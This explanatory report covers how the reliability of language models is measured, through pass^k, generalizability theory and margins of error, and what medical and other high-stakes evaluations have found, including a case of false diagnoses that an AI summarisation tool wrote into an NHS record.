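The results for credit agreements look worse than they are because the two Claude models failed on all ten. The agreements averaged 137 pages, and Anthropic's service didn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages. The four GPT and Gemini models got 81% to 87% of the fields right, so finding 13 facts in a very long document was much easier than writing out a very long record.

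Scores for sports results are low partly because the scoring treats a whole list of athletes as one field and can mark it wrong for differences in structure. The failure on company filings is clearer, since none of the 42 attempts produced a valid record. Across all the documents, 41 attempts returned nothing and 31 had a misplaced comma.

When Ferguson and colleagues repeated the test with the providers' own schema-enforcement modes, valid output fell from 51% to 37% of attempts, even though constrained decoding should have prevented the misplaced commas. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had worked in 26 of 42 attempts when it was part of the prompt. GPT-5's score on credit agreements dropped from 86.9% to 70.0%, although GPT-5.2's score on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the providers' limits may have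 changed. These modes should easily accept a medication record with four simple fields for each medicine.

### A familiar language and a rare one

Zero-shot prompting can do well on a structured task when the request is precise and the format is familiar. Fernandes, Matos-Carvalho and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to write Python functions for a rural network using LoRaWAN, a long-range radio protocol. Each function took several possible drone positions and had to find the one with the least signal loss or calculate the power received there.

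The three prompts contained no examples, but they specified the inputs, the result to return and the permitted libraries. Fernandes and colleagues ran each function and scored it from zero to five. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 gave consistently accurate solutions, and the smaller Phi-4 and LLaMA-3.3 also did well. The formulas are standard and Python is widely used, so the models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

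GPT-5 had more trouble with Alloy, a much less common language for describing precisely how the parts of a system may relate. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) gave it 43 requirements in English, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses". For each requirement, GPT-5 had to write three situations that satisfied it and three that broke it, for a total of 258 test cases. A program checked whether each case followed Alloy's rules and had the intended result.

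With a zero-shot prompt, only 118 of the 258 Alloy test cases GPT-5 wrote (46%) were valid. Of the 140 failures, 121 were syntax errors. A few-shot prompt with five example cases raised the number of valid cases to 247 (96%), which suggests that GPT-5 could mostly interpret the requirements but couldn't reliably write valid cases without examples. Cunha and Macedo think its training data contained few Alloy test cases.

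In two more runs of the few-shot prompt, success stayed near 96%, but the number of valid cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements. Even where the number stayed the same, the cases could differ.

Some mistakes recurred in all three runs. For the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues", GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, rather than the intended professors who teach a course together. Many of the researchers' students had made the same mistake. A grammar for Alloy might have prevented many of the syntax errors, but it would not have prevented any of the test cases based on the wrong meaning of "colleagues".

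## How is variation across prompts and runs measured?

An average score can hide changes in individual answers, as it did in the Alloy tests. Researchers can detect these changes by measuring how often a model gets the same question right on every attempt, or by working out how much of the variation in scores comes from questions, from wordings and from runs. The second method also shows how far off a test score could be.

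### Right once or right every time

If a model attempts the same question k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run several candidate programs and keep one that works. It is a poor guide to the practice's risk, because the practice has no quick way to tell which of four records for Mrs K. is right.

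To estimate both, a tester runs the question n times and counts the correct answers, c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The first formula subtracts from 1 the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only wrong answers. The second is the share that contain only correct answers. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

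Suppose the model records Mrs K.'s digoxin correctly in five of six runs. Five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six runs leave out the incorrect run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, since any four runs include a correct one. Raising the success rate to the fourth power gives (5/6)⁴, or 48%. Over many questions this shortcut gives too high a figure, because a lucky extra success raises the fourth power by more than an unlucky failure lowers it.

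Three invented models, all with 97% accuracy, show how much these measures can differ:

| How the model fails | pass@4 | Accuracy | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question fails 3% of the time | over 99.99% | 97% | 88.5% |
| 6% of questions fail half the time | 99.6% | 97% | 94.4% |
| 3% of questions always fail | 97% | 97% | 97% |

In the first row, errors are independent, so pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%. As long as the runs of each question are independent, any model with 97% accuracy has a pass^4 between 88.5% and 97%.

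If the practice runs each letter once, about three records in a hundred will be wrong, whichever of the three models it uses. A second run of the first model would give a different result for nearly every wrong record, so staff could check only the records where the two runs differ. They couldn't find errors this way with the last model, because its wrong records would be the same in both runs.

### Humanity's First Exam

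In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test built around pass^k. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

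Family pass^4 is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes the rule as 16 correct answers out of 16 and reports that the models ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. With six runs, a tester can calculate pass^4 for each prompt as above and multiply the four results. One wrong answer in a family's 24 runs cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

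The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The top five all reached 100% on family pass@4, so they could solve these tasks but didn't do so consistently.

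Astra's errors were far from independent and were concentrated in a few families. If they had been independent, its family pass^4 would have been 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. Its 2.2% error rate works out to an average of 0.35 wrong answers per set of 16, but only 7.6% of sets contained any, so those sets averaged between four and five wrong answers each.

With 136 prompt families, Astra's 92.4% has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 points. Kelly and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families at random. Drawing single prompts would have made the intervals too narrow, because the prompts in a family tend to fail together.

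*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). But 58% of the prompts include an image, so the models were roughly twice as likely to go wrong on a prompt with an image as on one without, a smaller difference than the 73% suggests. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The exam doesn't test discharge letters, but these results give the practice some reason to send them as text rather than as pictures of the page.

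These scores are not failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four runs. That excluded simple questions that all five always answered correctly, which are common in ordinary work. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the test may also be slightly harder for newer Google and Anthropic models if they share their predecessors' weaknesses.

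According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, lower than Astra's. Nobody reports a family pass^4 for the raters, so we can't tell from the exam whether people are more consistent.

### Reliability beyond correct answers

A system that entered Mrs K.'s medicines into the database by itself would be an agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out a task. Agents can fail in more ways than a model that only answers questions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measure them with twelve metrics:

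| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure on repeated runs, the kinds of action taken, their order, and the cost and time |
| Robustness | Performance when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

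Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is a task's success rate over several runs. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed and 1 if they all succeed or all fail, so the metric needs to be read alongside accuracy.

The formula also gives unstable agents scores that are too high when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeds at random on half its attempts would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Safety-critical uses need at least 99% accuracy, and at that level the metric hardly distinguishes one system from another, because an agent with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96.

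The robustness metrics divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and cap the result at 1. An agent therefore still scores 1 if, after a rewording, it fails ten tasks it had passed and passes ten it had failed.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the share of records that are correct, and it discriminates when wrong records tend to get lower confidence than correct ones. If a model states 95% confidence in every record and 95% of the records are correct, its confidence is well calibrated, but the practice can't use it to choose which records to check. The Brier score combines the two parts by averaging the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

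The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the harm. The overall index excludes this score because a 1% chance of catastrophe would almost vanish in an average.

A study of 15 models released over 24 months found that accuracy on two benchmarks rose noticeably but reliability improved only slightly. Models from the leading providers scored similarly, and consistency and predictability needed the most work. However, two thirds of the consistency score depends on whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time. An auditor may care about the steps and resources, but the practice mainly cares whether the record is right. Slow progress on the reliability index therefore doesn't necessarily mean equally slow progress in repeating correct answers. The study first appeared in February 2026, so it predates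 the newest models.

### Splitting the variation into components

Suppose the practice tests a model on 500 letters with one prompt and the model gets 82% of records right. The practice then needs to know how far that figure might be from the model's true accuracy on such letters. Psychologists faced a similar problem with exams, where a grade depends on the questions, the examiner and the day as well as the student. They developed generalizability theory to estimate how well a score would hold up under other equally acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply the theory to language models.

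Mark each record 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The theory treats the mark as the overall average plus four effects, each with its own variance component:

- **Question (σi²):** some letters are harder than others, whatever the wording.
- **Wording (σp²):** some prompts do better than others across all letters.
- **Question and wording together (σip²):** a prompt may help with some letters and hurt with others.
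- **Run (σr²):** the same letter and prompt can give different results when repeated.

If the tester gives N letters to the model in each of V wordings, with R runs of each combination, the average score has a variance of

Var(mean) = σi²/N + σp²/V + σip²/(NV) + σr²/(NVR)

Each component shrinks as the number of independent samples of it grows. A poor wording lowers the score on all 500 letters, so adding letters does not reduce σp².

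Take invented components of 0.10 for questions, 0.001 for wordings, 0.02 for the two together and 0.03 for runs. With 500 letters, one wording and one run,

Var(mean) = 0.10/500 + 0.001/1 + 0.02/500 + 0.03/500 = 0.0013

The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root of this variance, or 3.6 percentage points. The usual formula divides the variance of the 500 marks, 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.15, by 500 and takes the square root, which gives only 1.7 points. It leaves out the wording component, which causes most of the error here even though it is the smallest of the four. That component can't be estimated from data collected with a single wording.

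The same components show what extra testing would achieve:

| Test | Answers needed | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 letters, one wording, one run | 500 | 3.6 |
| 500 letters, one wording, ten runs | 5,000 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 letters, one wording, one run | 5,000 | 3.2 |
| 500 letters, each in ten wordings, one run | 5,000 | 1.8 |
| 500 letters, 50 for each of ten wordings, one run | 500 | 2.0 |

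Repeating the test ten times barely helps. Using ten times as many letters doesn't help much either, and it makes the usual formula more misleading, because the formula would then give 0.5 points. Spreading the original 500 letters over ten wordings removes nearly half the error without any extra model use. But each letter then appears in only one wording, so the tester can't see which letters are sensitive to wording.

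### Estimating the components

A tester can estimate the components from a pilot test that includes several wordings and repeats some runs. Differences between runs of the same letter and wording give σr². The tester estimates σp² from the variance of the wordings' average scores. These averages vary partly by chance, so their variance overstates σp² by (σip² + σr²/R)/N. In the invented case, the averages of the ten wordings would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points and a variance of 0.0011. Subtracting 0.05/500 leaves 0.001 as the estimate of σp². In practice, analysts fit a statistical model called a mixed model, which estimates all the components together and can handle missing answers.

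A handful of prompt wordings gives only a rough estimate of how much results vary with wording. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated ratings of students' written requests, four wordings gave a wording component of 0.053 with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings and asks two experts to confirm that they are equivalent.

The same example shows why agreement between runs can mislead. Repeated ratings from one model with one prompt agreed very well, with a typical coefficient of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the generalizability coefficient was only 0.74. This coefficient divides the variance due to real differences between the students' responses by that variance plus the error variance:

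1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74

The error of 0.386 is the sum of 0.108 from runs and 0.278 from prompts and models that ranked the responses differently. A check that only repeats runs counts the 0.278 as real differences between responses, which gives the higher figure of 0.93 (1.367 / 1.475). Five runs of the same prompt and model would raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while two prompts with two models would raise it to 0.88 with fewer calls.

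For one wording, pass^2 equals accuracy minus the variance component σr². With an accuracy of 82% and σr² of 0.03, the practice could expect 79% of letters to give a correct record twice in a row.

### Which margin of error applies?

The right standard error depends on what the score is meant to measure, and it isn't always the larger one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from NIST, the US standards agency, addresses this problem. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on all questions of that kind. The two need different margins of error even when the score is the same.

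The hypothetical test of 500 letters has at least three margins of error, depending on what the practice wants to know. The third also accounts for changes in the prompt's wording, which NIST's distinction does not cover.

| Claim | What could change | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| How this prompt does on these 500 letters | Runs | 0.8 |
| How this prompt does on letters like these | Letters and runs | 1.7 |
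| How the model does on letters like these, however worded the prompt | Letters, wordings and runs | 3.6 |

If the practice tests one prompt and then uses exactly that prompt, the second row applies and the usual formula is correct. The third row applies if the practice chooses a model based on someone else's published score, or if a colleague later rewrites the prompt. None of the three rows covers a new model version or letters from a different hospital.

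Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty and uses them to predict the chance of a correct answer. They applied it to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

The method also distinguishes between question sets with the same average accuracy. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. The table questions should therefore have a higher pass^2.

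### How wrong are published margins?

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) extends the variance formula to include temperature and the choice of AI judge, and calls the combined uncertainty "total evaluation error". In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so they understated the uncertainty by a factor of about two to three.

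The safety test used the AILuminate benchmark, and three language models judged whether each of 141 responses crossed safety lines. Differences involving these judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Repeating a single judge many times would have hidden most of the uncertainty. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design, with five wordings and eight runs, would cut it by another 5% at 120 times the cost.

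MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes AILuminate, funded Messing's salary, though the result was unfavorable to the benchmark. The test covered version 1.0. Later versions use one fixed evaluator, which removes disagreement between judges but could make the same mistake every time.

More data can make the problem worse, as in the invented case. Messing had AI judges score 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two responses. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, and the true value here was the average over all the judges and wordings in the study. With one judge and one wording, coverage was reasonable at 100 comparisons but fell to 78% at 2,000. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and wording, which differed slightly from the average.

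Some published margins of error leave out even the variation between questions. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 tasks at a computer's command line, and the margins on its leaderboard reflect only variation between repeated runs of those tasks. These margins separated four of 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also included variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs. In NIST's terms, the leaderboard's margins fit benchmark accuracy, but many readers would take the ranking as a claim about generalized accuracy.

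Choosing the highest-scoring of several prompts also tends to overstate how good that prompt is. Suppose the practice tries ten wordings that are equally good overall. With the invented components and 500 letters, chance alone gives each wording's score a standard deviation of about one point relative to the others, so the best of ten would look about 1.5 points better than it is. Companies can benefit from the same effect. Messing cites 27 private versions of Llama 4 that were tested on Chatbot Arena, with only the top scorer's result made public. With a single AI judge and wording, publishing the best of 27 would raise a rating by an estimated 56 points. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce the gain to 32 points. The practice can avoid the problem by retesting its chosen prompt on new letters.

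### When models disagree with one another

Generalizability theory can treat the choice of model as another source of variation. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings call transcripts on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, only 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another 33% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall, and 32% came from differences between models that varied by transcript.

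Agreement was good for sentiment, where the transcripts accounted for 74% of the variation. It was worst for the measure with the most explicit instructions, where the transcripts accounted for only 4%. That prompt asked the models to count specific words, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the length of the text. The models probably failed to carry out these instructions, since the texts averaged about 3,900 words and the models had no tools to count with. The rule was clear, so underspecification can't explain much of the disagreement.

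Boustanifar and Mansouri used inexpensive models from late 2025 and found that newer, stronger ones disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained. As long as the practice keeps using the model it tested, the choice of model isn't a source of random error. If the practice changes provider, its old test results may be a poor guide to the new system.

### Half the variance, or 2.7%?

Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of a model's variance to changes in the prompt, and more than half of the variance on MMLU when they combine all their models. On the same benchmark, Messing attributes only 2.7% to wording. Both estimates can be right because the studies changed different things and calculated these shares from different totals.

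Brittlebench's changes include typing errors and padding, whereas Messing used four clean wordings, whose average accuracies ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Messing excluded it as not equivalent to the others. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variation due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

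The total variances that the studies divide by differ even more. Romanou and colleagues divide by the variance of single answers. They ran each version once, so the share they attribute to prompts includes run-to-run variation. Messing divides by the variance of an average over 200 questions, four wordings and eight runs. When a new wording makes some answers right and others wrong, most of those changes cancel out in the average.

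The invented components show how large this effect can be. Set the wording component to zero, so that no wording is better overall, and keep 0.10 for questions, 0.02 for question and wording together, and 0.03 for runs. Romanou and colleagues' method would give a prompt share of

(0.02 + 0.03) / (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 33%

For an average over Messing's numbers of questions, wordings and runs, leaving out the variation between models, the share would be

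(0.02/800) / (0.10/200 + 0.02/800 + 0.03/6,400) = 5%

The model's behaviour is identical in both calculations. The first figure is closer to the practice's concern because it reflects variation on a single record, such as Mrs K.'s, rather than in an average of 200, but it mixes the effect of wording with that of repeated runs. The second is useful for comparing average scores.

Any such percentage also depends on how varied the test questions are. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this with KR-20, a reliability coefficient from educational testing. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points and got 4.72% of its decisions wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its decisions and 0.523 for perfectly correct ones, so the coefficient measured almost nothing about the judge. In simulations with the same error rate, changing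 how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

Differences in percentage points are easier to interpret. Messing's four wordings of MMLU differed by at most 1.4 points, which would rarely change the choice between two models unless their scores were already close. To find out how often rewording would change a patient's record, the practice would have to compare the records letter by letter. It would also have to run the original prompt repeatedly to see how many of the changes would have happened without rewording.

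## What have tests in medicine and other high-stakes fields found?

By comparing records letter by letter, the practice could measure how often rewording changes them, but not whether the changes would hurt a patient. Medical researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. The rewording studies count changed answers in fairly weak models, while the most detailed study of harm tests much stronger ones.

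### Rewording a patient's case

The newer rewording studies build on *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), which tested Llama 2 and models derived from it on the records of 2,400 real patients. The patients had come to a Boston hospital with abdominal pain, and each had appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder (cholecystitis), pancreas (pancreatitis) or colon (diverticulitis). In one version of the test, the model received the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and scan reports all at once and had to name the disease.

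The prompts, which appear to have been zero-shot, asked for the "final diagnosis". Hager and colleagues replaced that phrase and measured accuracy again for three models and four diseases. The table shows the largest changes, in percentage points:

| New phrase | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Main diagnosis" | 7.0 (Llama 2 Chat, diverticulitis) | 10.6 (WizardLM, cholecystitis) |
| "Primary diagnosis" | 8.7 (Llama 2 Chat, pancreatitis) | 5.2 (WizardLM, cholecystitis) |

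These are the extremes of 12 combinations for each phrase, so a typical change was smaller. Reordering the examination, laboratory results and scans also changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. The best order depended on the disease, so a doctor would have had to guess the diagnosis before choosing the order.

Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the same patients. The German doctors, who were still in training, averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American scored 92.5%. The models' averages were 16 to 25 points below the doctors'. The models also failed at a task that a one-line program does perfectly. Given a laboratory result and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of low results as low. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures don't show what current models can do.

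*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, from May 2026, credits Hager and colleagues with finding that phrasing changes performance by 8% to 50%, but they were citing work from outside medicine. The newer study's own results are less dramatic, and it checked more carefully that the rewording preserved the meaning.

The researchers used 200 multiple-choice questions, half from MedQA, which is based on the American medical licensing exam, and half from DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in ten ways, for instance by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three smaller models checked whether the original and reworded versions implied each other, two AI judges reviewed the ones that passed, and a clinician made the final decision. This left 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings.

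The researchers then gave these to 16 open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them with extra medical training. The prompts were zero-shot, with an instruction, the question and five options. The ranges cover all 16 models:

| | DiagnosisQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 42–80% | 29–72% |
| Rewordings that changed the answer | 7–16% | 7–17% |
| Questions that went from right to wrong, or the reverse, in at least one rewording | 18–34% | 15–37% |

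A model can have a low figure in the last row because it is consistently wrong, so the row does not rank the models by safety. Qwen2.5-1.5B has the lowest figure, 15%, but it got only 29% of the MedQA questions right in their original wording. It must therefore have answered at least 56 of the 100 questions wrong in every version. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical, the most accurate model on that set, has the highest figure, 37%.

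Reframing the question and switching from clinical to everyday language changed the most answers. Extra medical training made no consistent difference. In 14 comparisons between medical models and their general counterparts, only one difference in how often answers changed was significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. The models' confidence was also a poor indicator of errors. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 90% confidence in its MedQA answers, but 40% were right.

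Two choices in the method probably raised the figures. The researchers took whichever letter from A to E had the highest probability as the model's answer. This avoids random sampling, but it is one of the scoring methods that, according to Hua and colleagues, exaggerate prompt sensitivity. The researchers also compressed the models to save memory. Without compression, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 3% of the DiagnosisQA rewordings instead of 7%.

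The study didn't measure whether the changed answers were harmful, compare the models with doctors, or use reasoning mode. All 16 models are far weaker than the leading systems of December 2026, so the rates show that the problem exists in medical questions, but they don't show how common it is in a current product.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, a June 2026 paper by the same lead author, is weaker evidence. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama 3 and two older medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions. Each model answered 100 questions in their original form, 100 with medical terms replaced by synonyms and 100 with the sentences restructured. The paper's sample prompt is zero-shot. GPT-3.5's share of "valid" responses fell from 99.2% on the original questions to 96.1% with synonyms and 94.2% with restructured sentences.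 The other models' scores fell by similar amounts.

It isn't clear what these scores measure. The conclusion presents them as accuracy, but the formula counts valid responses, and a figure such as 99.23% can't be a simple count out of 100 answers. Two other measures compare the meaning of a response with that of a reference answer, but according to the paper, such measures can miss a negation. Some of the words used as synonyms also had different meanings. In one example, "stethoscope" replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body.

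The paper warns that altered prompts can lead to wrong dosages and missed findings, but it doesn't measure how often either happens. In its one example of a change that would matter to a patient, a model diagnosed a smoker with fluid on the lungs instead of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease after the sentences in the prompt were rearranged. The paper reports no human error rate, and the models it tested are several generations old.

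### Severe harm in NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) measures the potential consequences of errors and tests much newer models. Its latest version, from July 2026, contains 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. The cases come from written consultations at Stanford, in which a family doctor or other generalist describes a patient and a specialist replies with advice. The researchers altered details to protect the patients, and specialists approved each case.

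To grade the advice, the researchers had eight language models propose both good and bad options for what a doctor might do, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug. They condensed these to 4,249 options. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then independently rated every option from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an option rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower.

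The physicians also rated how much harm each error could cause. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians called it severe. If they disagreed, the researchers lowered it to the next level. This makes the severe category fairly strict, but the ratings are still opinions about what could happen.

In 24.6% of cases, the worst of the 20 language models and four clinical AI tools tested gave advice that could cause severe harm. The clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering, did better than the general models. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

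One sample case shows an error of the rarer kind. A woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the next infusion more slowly, with other drugs to reduce the reaction.

The high share of omissions partly reflects the scoring. Two Gemini models graded the responses, and they often marked an action as missing if the response implied it without stating it. They still agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The rates assume that the doctor treats the AI's answer as complete, and the researchers caution against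 reading them as rates of injury in real clinics.

Omission is still the more worrying error for the practice, because an incomplete answer can look like a complete one. Mrs K.'s letter includes a request for repeat blood tests in a week. The practice's prompt covers only medicines, so a record with every field correct would leave out the test that could show whether her digoxin level is safe.

The researchers used three prompts: the bare case, which they call zero-shot, and two versions that added instructions to give a thorough answer in about 200 or 500 words. The additions included no worked examples, so the comparison is between a vaguer zero-shot prompt and more explicit ones. The general models needed the extra instructions to do their best, as one would expect if the bare case didn't make clear how much the answer should cover. Many of the clinical tools did better without them, probably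 because their makers had already written detailed instructions into the product.

Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports a similar effect from a study led by Mount Sinai. A brief safety reminder reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% on prepared clinical instructions, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The reminder adds to the request rather than rewording it. The result suggests that some harmful answers come from omissions in the prompt as well as from gaps in the model's knowledge.

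NOHARM also tests small changes to its cases. For each case, specialists chose ten variations that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra detail in the medical history, making 1,100 versions in total. The clinical tools were more consistent across these versions than the general models.

Results for versions of the same case tended to agree, with a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.85. If ρ is that correlation, 11 versions of each of 100 cases carry about as much information as

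1,100 / (1 + 10ρ)

independent cases, or 116 to 183. NOHARM's headline of 1,100 tasks therefore makes it sound larger than it is. The same correlations imply that 15% to 50% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between versions of one case, including any run-to-run variation. So even with much newer models than those in the rewording studies, details that shouldn't matter may have changed some results.

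In a smaller study, Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions from patients to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found 5% to 13% of the responses unsafe, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). The two studies define harm differently, so their rates can't be compared directly.

### Models and doctors on the same cases

Language models made severe errors in up to a quarter of cases, but NOHARM found that recommending nothing at all produced more potential harm than any of the models did. This counts in the models' favour where the alternative is a long wait for a specialist.

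The researchers also ran a randomised study with 101 American doctors, who each wrote plans for six cases. They could use web searches and reference works but no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and anything for the other two. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model on the benchmark in April 2026 when given the shorter instructions. The score was a form of F1 in which a severe error weighs 24 times as much as a mild one.

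AI assistance improved the doctors' scores, but doctors who had it still scored lower than many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. On average, they sent it only 1.8 messages per case. Their plans with all of its recommendations added would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4, so the doctors and the model evidently made different mistakes.

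This is good evidence that models can beat generalists at writing a complete plan for a specialist's question, but weaker evidence that they are better doctors. The scoring rewards plans that spell everything out, and a doctor may not bother to write down a routine follow-up that a model would list. Language models also supplied the original list of options, which might favour the kind of advice they tend to give. The participants were generalists answering questions that generalists had found hard enough to send to a specialist, so the study doesn't show how specialists would have scored. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since then, and the gap may well have grown.

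Giving advice is also a different task from copying a dose out of a letter. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, from October 2026, is closer to what the practice needs. Its system pieces together the history of each patient with myeloma, a blood cancer, from a median of about 50 medical documents. According to the title, its results agreed with an expert reference standard about as well as experts do.

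That system is an agent guided by predefined skills, so its results don't apply directly to a single zero-shot prompt. But the researchers also compared it with simpler methods on five open-weight models, and its advantage was smaller on the two that were strongest to begin with. With a strong enough model, a simpler approach may do nearly as well. The researchers couldn't test the leading commercial models because privacy rules barred them from sending the records outside the hospital. The study used existing records and didn't test whether the system would change treatment.

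People make errors in records too. In the radiation oncology study mentioned earlier, reviewers found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong. If the practice's staff enter doses with a similar error rate, a model that gets 3% of them wrong would be an improvement, unless its mistakes are more dangerous or harder to notice. The practice can't make that comparison until it checks a sample of its own entries.

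### Finance and engineering

Some of the tests already described are relevant to high-stakes work outside medicine, although they count wrong outputs rather than financial losses or accidents. With zero-shot prompts, most of GPT-5's failures in Alloy were syntax errors, which a program can reject immediately. The invalid records of company filings would be useless to an accountant, but they are just as easy to notice.

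Most of NOHARM's severe errors can easily go unnoticed, because nothing in an incomplete plan stops a program or a reader from accepting it. Engineering has similar errors. GPT-5 misread "colleagues" in some test cases, even with examples in the prompt, and an engineer who relied on those test cases could approve a faulty design.

Neither study measured a human error rate. But a person needs about eight hours to prepare the record of one company filing, so a firm might accept a model's draft with a fair number of errors if checking it took much less time. Most of the models tested are no longer current, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

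### A false diagnosis in a real record

In 2025 a man in London who didn't have diabetes received an invitation to a screening appointment for people with the disease. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) traces the mistake to a summary in his medical record written by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. The summary wrongly listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, and it included a made-up hospital address.

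The man assumed that the letter was a clerical error. According to the account published by Patient Safety Learning, a nurse asked about the diagnosis during a routine blood test the next day, and they looked through his notes together. He later requested his full record and found the entry that had introduced the diabetes diagnosis. It was labelled "generated by Annie AI" and dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis.

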